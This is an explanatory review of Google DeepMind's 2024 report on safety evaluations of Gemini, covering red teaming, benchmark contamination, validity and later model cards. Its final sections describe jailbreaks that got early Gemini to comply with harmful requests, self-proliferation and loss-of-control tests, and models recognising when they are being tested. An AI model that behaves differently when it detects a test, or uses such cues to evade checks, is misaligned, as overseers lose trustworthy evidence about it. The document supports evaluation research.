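# Google DeepMind's 2024 Report on Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations

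## What the report is and what it claims

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) is a short report on how Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, tests its models for harm. Laura Weidinger, Joslyn Barnhart and 17 co-authors draw on the testing of Gemini, the family of general-purpose models behind Google's Gemini chatbot. They argue that developers should start from theory about possible harms, cover familiar and new risks in one programme, and combine several kinds of test from training through deployment.

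Weidinger and colleagues posted the report on arXiv, an open repository of research papers, on 22 April 2024. It runs ten pages before the bibliography. Weidinger, Barnhart and Jenny Brennan are the lead authors, and Allan Dafoe and William Isaac are the senior authors. Sixteen of the nineteen authors are affiliated with Google DeepMind and three with Google Research. The report's three main parts cover choosing what to test, designing the tests, and the governments, companies and researchers outside Google DeepMind who have a stake in the results.

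### The occasion

Gemini Ultra, the largest of the three sizes in the first Gemini generation, prompted most of this testing. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced the family on 6 December 2023. Google put the mid-sized model into its chatbot, then named Bard, the same day, but held Ultra back for "extensive trust and safety checks", which included attempts by outside parties to make the model misbehave. Ultra reached the public on 8 February 2024, when *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) announced a paid service that ran on it. The report came out about ten weeks later.

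Governments had meanwhile begun to ask for tests of this kind. In July 2023 several AI companies, including Google, accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to test new models for risks ranging from biological weapons and hacking to discrimination, to bring in independent experts, and to publish their safety evaluations. The document calls such evaluations "an open area of scientific inquiry", so the companies were promising tests whose methods were still unsettled. An American executive order, a G7 code of conduct and a British summit on AI safety followed before the end of the year, and Google's *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update* lists them all as milestones. Weidinger and colleagues write that the White House commitments, the executive order, the G7 code and the European Union's AI Act shaped their approach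 to testing.

### The basic terms

A safety evaluation is an empirical test of an AI system's components, capabilities, behaviour or effects to find out what harm the system may cause. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the models of that name, gives a simple example in which testers showed the model a picture of a person and asked what level of education that person had. A picture rarely shows how educated someone is, so a model that answers anyway may be guessing from a stereotype.

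Many safety evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. BBQ, which Google DeepMind ran on Gemini, is a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Its bias score runs from −1, where the answers counter a stereotype, to 1, where they reinforce it, and Gemini's average stayed close to zero. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* notes that people design benchmarks for replication and usually automate them. Repeating a benchmark therefore takes little effort, but evaluators cannot use a fixed list of questions to investigate a weakness when one appears.

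In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully, and they can change tactics as they go. Weidinger and colleagues take their definition from *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a paper by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google DeepMind helped to found. The paper defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. When red teamers attacked early versions of Gemini, simple jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training) were enough to make the model comply with requests that promoted violence, self-harm and dangerous substances.

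Data contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can spoil a test that once worked well by making scores misleading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a clear case in a benchmark of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about those problems. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce either the human-written solution or the exact wording of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, it estimated that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken.

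The other problem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimise for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. A company could climb the ranking this way without improving its model. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score carried an independent, normally distributed error, the highest score would be, on average, about two standard deviations of that error above the true value.

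With both problems in mind, Weidinger and colleagues separated the tests that guide a model's builders from the tests that inform a release decision. The release tests use prompts the builders have not seen.

The last is the model card, a developer's public summary of a model's design, uses, limits and test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a one- to two-page record to accompany each released model, with figures on bias and fairness as well as performance. Google's technical report on Gemini has a card for Gemini Ultra in its appendix.

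### Three lessons and four calls

The report's main claim about theory is that frameworks are "invaluable" for organising the many risks, modalities (kinds of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video), measures and aims that a testing programme has to cover. In their work on Gemini, Google's teams sorted harmful requests into about 20 types and prepared hostile text prompts in 12 languages. That makes about 240 combinations, before counting images, video or differences between users. Nobody can test everything, and a team without a theory of which harms matter will tend to run whatever tests already exist. The report concludes that evaluators should measure what matters rather than what is easy to measure.

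Weidinger and colleagues also want the people who theorise about harm to work with the people who build tests. For example, a team that translates its English hate speech prompts into Japanese will get fluent prompts, but the test may miss the harm it was built to find, because hate speech targets different groups in Japan than in the United States. The team needs someone who knows the society and someone else who can turn that knowledge into prompts and a scoring rule that raters can apply thousands of times. They report that after a first pilot, most of their tests went through several rounds of revision between model developers and subject experts.

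The remaining lesson is the most contentious because it concerns a division within the field. Some researchers work mainly on established harms already seen in deployed systems, such as biased output, privacy breaches and risks to children, while others work mainly on emerging risks they expect from more capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. Weidinger and colleagues found that much the same methods, infrastructure and institutions serve both kinds of work, although public discussion often treats them as separate. They urge the two communities not to work "in silos".

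The Gemini tests give this some support. For child safety, specialists developed hostile prompts and judged the model's answers. For biological, radiological and nuclear information, subject experts judged its answers to 50 hostile questions in each field. These are nearly the same test with different experts. But to measure hacking ability, the testers gave the models a command line and a series of capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into computer systems, and the bias tests included nothing similar. The evaluations seem to share more in how a company organises them (who writes the prompts, who judges, who sees the results) than in the tests themselves.

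The abstract ends with four calls to action:

- advance the science of evaluation rapidly;
- build new evaluations into the development and governance of AI;
- establish norms and standards on a scientific footing;
- promote a robust ecosystem of evaluators.

These are addressed to governments, academics and civil society as much as to other developers. The authors name nine bodies already working on standards, including the International Organization for Standardization and the British, American and Japanese AI safety institutes, and expect agreement among them to take time. On the ecosystem, they admit that outside testing uses a developer's computing power and engineers' time. They set no timetable for any of the four.

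### Two abstracts

Google DeepMind's website has a different abstract under the same title and date. It contains the same three lessons in slightly different words, with "present harms and dangerous capabilities" in place of the arXiv version's "established and emerging harms". It also includes a claim that is not in the arXiv abstract, that "safety evaluations are a public good". Economists use that term for something that many people can benefit from at once and that is hard to charge for, so markets tend to supply too little of it. On that view, there is an economic argument for the four calls, because a company that pays for better tests bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit.

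The author lists also differ. The website names 15 people, with Toby Shevlane second, so a citation based on it would read "Weidinger, Shevlane and colleagues (2024)". The arXiv version does not list Shevlane. The website omits five of the arXiv authors: Barnhart, who is a lead author on arXiv, and Jilin Chen, Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Ho and Iason Gabriel.

A month later, Google summarised the report in a company paper, *End-to-end responsibility* (2024). The summary appears under the heading "Emerging risks", even though the report argues against treating those risks separately. It highlights only one finding, the distinction between development and assurance evaluations, which is not among the report's three main lessons.

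### An account of experience

The report describes Google DeepMind's approach to safety evaluation, including what the authors found useful and recommend to others. They call the result "only a snapshot in time". The report gives no test scores, and it doesn't compare methods or measure whether the approach reduced harm.

The results are in the technical report on Gemini, which describes most of them in words. The few numbers include the BBQ score and the average score from a check on toxic language during training, which stayed at around 6%. Google says that violations of its content policies fell over time and that medical advice and harassment still need work, but it does not give the rates. The experiments on whether Gemini could persuade or deceive people had "mixed" results.

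This limits the evidence for the lessons. Calling theoretical frameworks "invaluable" implies that the testing would have gone worse without them. Checking that would take something like two teams testing the same model, one with a framework and one without, and a count of the serious failures each team missed. The report contains no such comparison. Showing that the whole approach made Gemini safer would take even more evidence, for instance a record of harmful incidents after release, compared with the record of a similar model that had been tested less. According to the report, Google DeepMind monitors incidents, but the report gives no counts.

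Outsiders cannot rerun the tests. Google DeepMind keeps its release-stage prompts secret even from its own model builders, which is a sensible defence against contamination, and the report warns that fully open tests would become unreliable. It also says that the scientific community should see and question evaluation methods. A developer can do both by publishing its methods in full and keeping the prompts secret. But the report covers all of the company's safety testing in ten pages, which leaves little room for method, and it describes no test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

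The report is good evidence of what a large developer says it did, written by the people who did it at a time when few companies had published anything similar at this level of generality. It is much weaker evidence that other developers should do the same. Support for that has to come from the arguments and surveys the authors cite, the fuller records Google has published elsewhere, and work by people outside Google. The authors write that, in time, some risks will probably turn out to have been overestimated, and others underestimated or missed. They do not name these risks or give probabilities, so readers cannot later measure how accurate the forecast was.

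## The arguments and surveys behind the choice of what to test

A new technology is easiest to change before it is widely used, but that is also when developers know least about the harm it will do. Weidinger and colleagues cite this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, as a reason to test a model at several points between training and deployment. During training, testers can only look for harms that somebody has already thought of, so the dilemma also explains why the researchers emphasize foresight, the structured work of anticipating harms.

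### From a possible harm to a test

The authors think foresight works best in teams that combine people who understand what is technically new about a model with people who understand how technology harms people. For Gemini, the teams drew on published lists of risks and on impact assessments of the models in development. Google DeepMind also monitors incidents involving deployed systems, which lets it check its predictions against events. Earlier releases had suggested that people would ask the model about medicine, employment and current affairs, so the teams paid particular attention to its answers on those subjects.

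The company ranks the resulting risks using its safety policy for Gemini, which has rules on matters such as child safety, hate speech and factual accuracy, and outside promises such as the White House commitments. Written rules give testers a standard for marking answers. But the ranking follows what the company has promised, which may not reflect where the most harm is likely. The report gives no estimates of likelihood or severity, and no rule for choosing between a common mild harm and a rare grave one. According to the report, the company can revise the policy when a test exposes a new problem or an ambiguous rule.

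The last step is to turn each risk into something measurable. In the Gemini test that asked about a pictured person's education, testers cannot directly observe the model's reliance on stereotypes, so they count "ungrounded inferences", which are answers that the picture does not support.

The count measures only part of the problem. A model that guessed "university degree" for everybody would fail every item without treating any group differently, so testers also need to compare its guesses across pictures of different people. A model that refused every question about people would get a perfect score but be useless. A model that declined the direct question might still describe the person as a cleaner when a user asked for a short story about the picture.

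### The three layers

The report takes its main framework from Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. Four of the report's authors also worked on that paper. It sorts tests into three layers according to what the testers examine:

- **capability**: the model and its parts, including its outputs and training data;
- **human interaction**: what happens to people who use the model, and how well it works for different groups;
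- **systemic impact**: effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to examine each component of a system for ways it could fail and treat the sum of those checks as an assessment of the whole. This works for a contained industrial process but works badly where people and software interact freely, because an accident can happen without any single part breaking. In the 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI and argue that whether a capability does harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and in what setting.

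The layers don't have to be evaluated in order. For example, economists can study the effects of a comparable older technology before a new model exists. The authors assign the main responsibility for capability tests to developers and for interaction tests to the companies that build applications. Governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study systemic impact.

### Misinformation at each layer

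At the capability layer, testers check whether the model's output is false. They can compare its statements with Wikipedia, or ask questions that many people get wrong and see whether the model gives the same wrong answers. These tests measure how often the model makes false statements, but false statements don't always mislead. The paper's example is a video of a cat scuba diving, which is fictitious but unlikely to fool anyone. True material can also mislead, as when someone posts a real photograph as evidence of something it does not show.

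An experiment with people is needed to find out whether readers believe a model's output. Several studies cited in the paper found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than misinformation written by humans. Such experiments could change which of two models looks safer. Suppose model A gives false answers 2% of the time, and readers believe half of them. Model B gives false answers 5% of the time, but they are odd enough that readers believe only a tenth. In 1,000 answers, A misleads readers ten times and B five times, although B looks worse on the capability test.

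Experiments can also reveal problems with a remedy. For example, when a platform labels some items as fake, people may become more likely to believe the unlabeled ones. Testing only the model's output would miss this effect, because the labels don't change the output.

Whether a falsehood spreads depends on much more than the model and one reader. In May 2023 an AI-generated image circulated widely on Twitter, and several news outlets falsely reported an explosion at the Pentagon. The US stock market briefly dipped. A laboratory study might have shown that people found the image convincing, but the dip also depended on editors and traders. To study such effects, researchers can measure how much synthetic material a population sees, or track public trust in the media. But this evidence arrives after release, and many other things affect trust. It also gives a developer little idea of what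 to fix in the model, and the capability test is much more useful for that.

The example makes a good logical case for using all three layers, because each kind of test provides information that the others don't. But it doesn't show how a developer should divide a budget among them. An experiment with several hundred people costs far more than another run of a benchmark, and the paper has no data on how much additional harm the experiment would prevent.

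### What the surveys counted

Weidinger and colleagues also used the framework to survey existing evaluations. They and their reviewers collected every relevant evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included a paper or online report only if it contained an evaluation and results from applying it to a generative AI system. They then sorted the evaluations by output type, risk area and layer.

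Three quarters of the evaluations examined text. The team found four evaluations of audio output and none of video. Even the risks with more evaluations were covered narrowly. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 60 dealt only with text and 17% covered links between binary gender and occupation. Most of the evaluations were at the capability layer.

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) used a systematic search, a stronger basis for a survey than the earlier list of evaluations that colleagues already knew. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, read the documentation of major models, followed citations and invited submissions through a public form. They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. The pattern was much the same,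 again with four evaluations of audio and none of video.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contains the most quoted figures from this review: less than 6% of the evaluations accounted for human interaction with AI, and less than 10% considered broader context. In a collection of just over 200, that means about a dozen and about twenty evaluations, respectively. The figures stop at December 2023, so they describe the field around the time of the report and may be well out of date for 2026.

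All thirteen people who wrote the 2023 survey were among the sixteen who wrote the 2024 survey, and all of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the second survey improves on the first but doesn't independently check it. The search covered only English-language publications, and the team did not assess their quality, so a benchmark that runs overnight counts the same as a year-long field study. Companies also test products on users without publishing the results, so the true share of interaction testing may be higher than the survey found.

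The strongest evidence that developers reuse whatever tests exist is the 2024 paper's account of two sets of sentences, Winogender and WinoBias. Researchers built them to study how well language models work out which person a pronoun refers to. Because the sentences pair genders with occupations, developers began to use them as general tests of social bias. People who built bias tests for image generators then copied the focus on gender and occupation, even when writing new tests from scratch. Rauh and colleagues point out that a narrow measure that suited its first purpose became a standard measure of a very broad problem, and several other forms of bias went unmeasured. A team that started from a list of possible harms would have been more likely to notice these omissions.

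Tests that involve conversation are similarly biased towards one kind of use. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), most safety evaluations score single responses to prompts that researchers wrote, and the few that run over several turns mostly assume a malicious user. This leaves out people who mean no harm and talk to a chatbot regularly for months.

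### One programme for all risks

The report's case for covering established harms and emerging risks together also builds on the 2023 paper. Weidinger and colleagues argue that research on ethics and research on extreme risks split partly because the first studied present harms and the second studied distant ones. They argue that this gap is closing because the same general-purpose models now raise both kinds of concern. They also expect risks such as bias to persist in changing forms as models improve, so that knowledge of today's harms helps predict later ones.

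Their framework fits dangerous biology as well as misinformation. At the capability layer, testers check whether a model will produce hazardous information. At the interaction layer, they study how easily a malicious person could use it, or how likely a careless laboratory worker is to follow dangerous instructions by accident. At the systemic layer, they model how a new pathogen might be distributed.

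Some support comes from outside Google. In *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (2024), Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, describe evaluations by seven choices, including the setting, the source of the prompts, the length of the test and the method of scoring. They apply this list to an imagined fairness test and to three real evaluations of biological threats, by RAND, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the RAND and OpenAI studies, researchers compared participants who had only the internet with participants who also had an AI system. The same design would work for misinformation, with some people reading articles written by a model and others reading articles written by humans.

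But a vocabulary general enough to describe any evaluation will describe both kinds, so the fit proves little. The three biological evaluations also differed considerably from one another. Google DeepMind's evaluation used single prompts written with experts and counted problematic answers, with no comparison group.

The methods differ most in how they treat the frequency of a harm. If a model answers safely on all *n* randomly chosen prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a clean result on 1,000 prompts, the rate could therefore be as high as 0.3%. That limit is useful for stereotyped answers, but for help with a weapon it would still allow 30 failures in 10,000 malicious requests. The tests of Gemini used 50 hostile questions in each weapons-related field, so even a perfect score in a field would be compatible with a failure rate of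 about 6%. People who study extreme risks therefore often need to know whether a skilled person who tries hard can get serious help from a model at all, which they can't learn from an average over many prompts.

Incident data is also uneven, since emerging risks are by definition ones that people expect but have not yet seen. The 2023 paper marks each of its examples as real or hypothetical. For instance, it marks a chatbot leaking someone's payment details as real and a model explaining how to create a new biohazard as hypothetical. Monitoring incidents can correct a mistaken forecast about a real harm much sooner than one about a hypothetical harm.

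Weapons tests also need more secrecy than bias tests. A leak of bias questions mainly spoils the test, but if weapons questions leak along with expert answers, the answers could help someone build a weapon. This limits how far outsiders can examine weapons tests, whereas bias tests improve when members of the affected groups can read them and object.

There is a good case for specialised work. A virologist can tell whether a protocol would work but has no special ability to recognise an insult aimed at disabled people. A single programme also has to divide one budget between frequent, measurable harms and rare ones that leave no data, and whichever side has more influence in the company may crowd out the other. Specialists in extreme risks face their own shortage of tests. Apollo Research warns in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that policymakers and companies overestimate how many high-quality safety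 tests exist for the most advanced models and underestimate how long new ones take to build.

Google DeepMind's own structure partly reflects this. Weidinger and colleagues describe a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews the company's work on ethical and safety grounds, and a separate Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Safety Council for extreme risks. The argument for sharing is strongest for computing infrastructure, rater training, experimental design and the process for bringing results into release decisions. It is weak for the choice of experts, the standard for passing and the rules on publication.

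### What makes a test valid

However a team picks its risks, its results are useful only if the tests are valid, meaning that they measure what their makers say they measure and support the conclusions people draw. The report distinguishes internal validity, which is whether testers are "obtaining accurate measurements", from external validity, which is whether results hold in other settings. It gives the trouble with prompts translated from English as an example of a problem with internal validity.

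"Internal validity" is an awkward choice of term. In experimental social science, it usually means that a study supports a claim about cause and effect, such as that the treatment caused the difference between two groups. Weidinger and colleagues also use the term differently across papers. In the 2023 paper, they say that internal validity fails when a test captures only part of its target, while their 2025 paper with Raji groups it with reliability, under the heading of experimental consistency.

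*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats AI evaluation as a problem of social science measurement and offers a more precise vocabulary. Its framework, adapted from political science, has four levels. A background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a word such as "stereotyping". A systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to observable things. Measurement instruments are tools such as questions, instructions for raters and scoring rules. Measurements are the resulting numbers.

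In the picture test, the background concept is stereotyping of people in images. The systematized concept might be "attributing a trait to a person without visual evidence, in a way that varies with the person's apparent social group". The pictures, questions and scoring rule are the instruments, and the rate of such answers is the measurement. Writing out the systematized concept shows that counting guesses is not enough, because the definition requires a comparison between groups. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often skip this step and go straight from a loose idea to a benchmark. People who know the harm but not the engineering then have nothing they can easily criticise.

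The paper lists seven kinds of evidence about validity, and internal validity is not among them. The closest match to what the report means by that term is content validity, which concerns whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept and whether the instruments match the definition. In an example from their own work in industry, the authors had defined text that demeans social groups by a set of linguistic patterns that left out calling disabled people "inspirational". Raters could have applied the definition perfectly and still missed it. A translated set of hate speech prompts likewise leaves out important parts of the concept.

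"Content validity" would be a better name than "internal validity" for what the report describes. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to read false articles written by a model or by a human, then ask how well written the articles were. The study has good internal validity in the usual sense, because random assignment means that any difference between the groups probably comes from the articles. But it has poor content validity as a study of deception, because people can admire an article without believing it. A team that uses one name for both properties could check for internal validity and assume the study also had content validity.

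The two accounts are closer on external validity, but Wallach and colleagues are stricter. The report suggests using varied prompts, taking ideas from how customers already use a model, and recruiting users. Wallach and colleagues would have testers first state which population of outputs they care about, such as those from typical or hostile use, and then sample from it. This is difficult for an unreleased model, because testers can't just replay conversations from an older product, where what people typed depended on the older model's replies. Testers could simulate users instead, but they would then have to show that the simulations behave like real people.

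## How Google DeepMind says it tests its models

Weidinger and colleagues spread tests over a model's life to address the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change before its effects are known. During training, developers can still change the data or the behaviour they reward, but testers have to work from early signs of harm, such as stereotyped answers. After release, testers can count real incidents and see how the model behaves inside a product, but by then customers depend on it and some harm has already happened.

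The dilemma is milder for a chatbot than for a motorway because Google runs Gemini on its own servers and can retrain the model or add a filter after release. Tests after release can therefore still prevent a lot of harm. They help much less with irreversible harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, so for emerging risks Google has to rely mostly on tests before release.

### From impact assessment to launch

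For Gemini Ultra, the work began with an impact assessment. Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team wrote down the benefits and harms it expected from the model's handling of text, images and video. The team considered offensive and violent output, surveillance, and the model's effects on the environment and the economy. Google then used the categories in the safety policy to judge whether the model was ready to launch.

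Most of the later testing was either development evaluations, which guide the model's builders, or assurance evaluations, which inform the release decision. In one development evaluation, Google had the model continue 10,000 harmless pieces of text and scored the results for toxicity.

| | Development evaluation | Assurance evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The model's builders | A group outside the model team |
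| When | Throughout training | Usually at the end of a training run or another milestone |
| Prompts | Internal sets and public benchmarks | Sets that the builders cannot see |
| What the builders learn | How each version performs | High-level findings only |
| What it informs | The next changes to the model | The decision to release |

The assurance results went to the Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior Google DeepMind experts. Before the first Gemini release, the council met to learn what the tests measured so that its members could interpret the results. That order is sensible because people who understand a test in advance have less room to explain away a bad score. But Weidinger and colleagues don't give a score that would have stopped the release, and they don't mention any release that the council delayed. The council's members also work for the company that wants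 to release the model. The assurance tests are independent of the model's builders but not of Google, which is one reason outside groups also tested Ultra.

The council can also ask for new tests. Its reviews of early multimodal models showed that Google lacked good ways to measure discriminatory bias across combinations of text, images and video. Researchers then adopted some existing tests and built others.

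Google tested Gemini Advanced, the paid service that ran on Ultra, separately from the model because the service had safety filters that the model lacked. In one exercise, 164 employees from 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries and conversations. According to Weidinger and colleagues, product teams launch gradually, starting with trusted testers, run further tests before expanding to some new countries or languages, and monitor user feedback after launch.

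### Why the release prompts stay hidden

Hiding the prompts deals with data contamination, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a prompt that never reached its training data. It also limits the effect of Goodhart's law, because developers who can't see the test have to make more general fixes instead of correcting the model's answers one prompt at a time.

This protection weakens as the hidden test is reused. If the model team submits one version after another and keeps whichever scores best, it is optimising for the test without ever reading it. Google's rule that only high-level findings go back to the team reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

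The way Google made the prompts also limits the tests. For text, a language model wrote hostile prompts based on examples that people had collected and checked. Reviewers filtered and rewrote them, and Google then split the set into a development part and an assurance part. The split is a good way to check whether the builders have overfitted to the development part. But both parts have the same origins, so they probably share many gaps. If nobody thought of hiding a harmful request in a long legal contract, for example, neither part will test for it.

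Tests also become less useful as models get better at them. In the Gemini tests, accuracy on most of the bias benchmarks quickly came close to 99%, which made it hard to tell models apart. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests later had the same problem. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company kept one benchmark of hacking skills and retired the other tests because they added little information.

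### Human attackers and automated graders

Weidinger and colleagues used both the fixed sets of prompts and human raters who adapted their prompts to Gemini's replies. This let them find failures specific to Gemini that prompts written for models in general would have missed.

Google's specialists red-teamed Ultra in two ways. In adversary simulations, they chose an attacker, a motive and a goal, then acted as that attacker. The attackers ranged from an unskilled person willing to spend several hours to someone able to fine-tune the model (train it further). In the other, more structured method, they compared failures across demographic groups and levels of hostility, and drew on medical experts, fact checkers and people with relevant lived experience. These testers found weaknesses even with mildly hostile prompts, and more of their attacks succeeded when the prompts were very hostile. Once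 red teamers find a weakness, Google can build an automated test for it and run that test on later models.

Testing the models exposes people to disturbing material. A Google DeepMind committee on human research reviewed the proposed tests. Protections included special training, the right to opt out, limits on hours and a living wage. Raters who judged hostile images could also get wellbeing support. The report gives no figures on how many people opted out or how the work affected them, so readers can't tell how well the protections worked.

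Human raters are also slow, which matters most for rare harms. Weidinger and colleagues mention the need to run a model on very large numbers of prompts quickly, and they note that this can strain the company's testing infrastructure. A short calculation shows why the numbers get so large. If each reply has a probability *p* of being harmful, and the replies are independent, the chance of seeing at least one harmful reply in *n* trials is:

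1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a harm occurs once in 10,000 replies. A test of 1,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of catching it. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 replies and reaches 95% with about 30,000. A service that gave a million replies a day would produce the harm about 100 times daily. These figures assume the trials are independent, and 30,000 rewordings of one question would reveal much less than 30,000 different questions.

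People can't read 30,000 replies for every version of a model, so Google used automated classifiers to imitate human raters and flag violations of its safety policy. A classifier that works well on average can still perform poorly on rare harms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies in the example above, it would raise about 300 false alarms, compared with about three real cases, and people would have to sort through them. Google also trained its classifiers on conversations with earlier models, so they may be worse at spotting failures that only newer models produce. Weidinger and colleagues call automated evaluation promising but say the field is still learning its limits, and they expect it to complement other methods. They also see promise in tests that examine a model's internal activity as well as its replies.

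### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The report contains little about how Google tested for emerging risks. The company had published a separate paper on its dangerous-capability tests in March 2024, a month before this report. It had already summarised the results for the first Gemini models before that paper came out.

In the hacking tests, Ultra solved several entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with tasks that required longer exploration and planning. They were also poor at spotting security flaws in source code. In the persuasion and deception tests, the models talked one-to-one with human participants and sometimes influenced or deceived them.

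Other tests examined whether a model could act on its own. In the self-proliferation tests, software agents running on Gemini tried tasks that would help them acquire resources or improve themselves, and did not come close to succeeding at most of them. The testers also checked whether the models would notice and use opportunities to change the computer systems around them, and found that they generally didn't without hints.

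For chemical weapons, Google graded the models' answers to more than 360 closed-ended questions about hazards, without human raters. These results and the experts' judgements of biological, radiological and nuclear answers suggested that the models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

These tests were much more informative than the content safety tests because they showed which tasks the models could and couldn't do. They also became the basis for a formal policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* dates the framework's first version to 17 May 2024, less than a month after the report. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. It also sets lower alert thresholds. A model that crosses one may reach a critical capability level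 before the next assessment.

Capabilities have grown quickly since then. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges in one set but none of the 13 in a newer set. This performance reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, but Google DeepMind judged that the model was still below the critical level.

### The model cards of 2026

The distinction between development and assurance evaluations is harder to find in Google's recent documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists development evaluations, human and automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews before release. Neither that card nor the 2026 cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash use the term "assurance evaluation" or name the Responsibility and Safety Council.

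Much of the distinction remains in practice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* still gives the same two purposes for testing, to improve the model's safety and to inform decisions. Specialists outside the model team do the human red teaming and pass only high-level findings back to that team. Each model must meet child safety thresholds before launch. But the cards don't mention hidden prompt sets, which were the main defence against contamination in 2024. Google may well still use them, since the list of tests in the Gemini 3 Pro card is explicitly incomplete.

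Finding even this much takes some effort. A reader of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) who wants to know how the company approached content safety has to go back through the 3.7 card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the 3.5 card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* to reach the explanation in the Gemini 3 Pro card. (An earlier card, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, caused a public dispute.)

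Google DeepMind reports its content safety results as changes from an earlier model and gives no absolute violation rates. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), the score for unsafe text replies fell by 3.9 percentage points from Gemini 3 Flash. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the same score rose by 1.17 points from 3.6 Flash. In the 3.8 card, the score for unsafe replies across several languages rose by 5.4 points.

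Google DeepMind describes that last result as a slight regression, but the card doesn't give the violation rates needed to judge whether it was slight. The same increase of 5.4 percentage points could take the rate from 1% to 6.4%, which is more than six times as many violations, or from 40% to 45.4%, a modest worsening of a very bad record. Readers can't work out the rate by adding up the changes from card to card, because Google keeps revising the tests and warns that results from different cards are not directly comparable.

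Google's staff reviewed the replies that the automated graders had flagged in these tests and found them to be overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". This is somewhat reassuring about the flagged replies, but it provides no information about harmful replies the graders missed.

The cards report content safety and frontier safety separately and by different standards. For content safety, Google mostly compares a model with its predecessor. Under that standard, five releases could each be one point worse than the last without any looking alarming. For frontier safety, Google asks whether the model has reached a fixed level, but it doesn't run the full set of tests on every model. It tested 3.7 Flash directly. For 3.5 Flash it relied mainly on results from the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, with some extra hacking tests, and for 3.8 Flash it relied on the results for 3.7. This saves a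 lot of expert time, but it depends on less labor-intensive tests to detect when a new model has become meaningfully more capable.

The two headings suggest some breadth, since Google considers both hate speech and weapons before it releases a model. They don't show whether the two groups of testers share staff, tools or lessons, as the report recommended. Separate headings could just make a long document easier to read. The published results are also narrower than the earlier ones in some respects. The five content safety scores in each card cover policy violations, tone and unjustified refusals, but the cards include no measure of bias like the BBQ score that Google published for the first Gemini models.

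Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, is much longer than the Flash model cards. Its frontier safety chapter runs from page 13 to past page 90 and separates misuse by people from loss of control over the model. The misuse part covers weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation, with a section on outside testing for each, and then the safeguards against misuse. The part on loss of control includes an assessment of whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although AI was automating some components while people remained involved.

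### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Weidinger and colleagues do not discuss evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. Recognising one may change how the model behaves. The omission was reasonable for a short report in 2024, because the first Gemini models showed little awareness of their surroundings. By August 2026, Google DeepMind had found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could tell when it was in a testing environment, although it could not get around the restrictions there.

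Hiding the prompts prevents a model from remembering the answers, but the model can still recognise that it is being tested. The clues might be an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave, or a mention of a "sandboxed environment".

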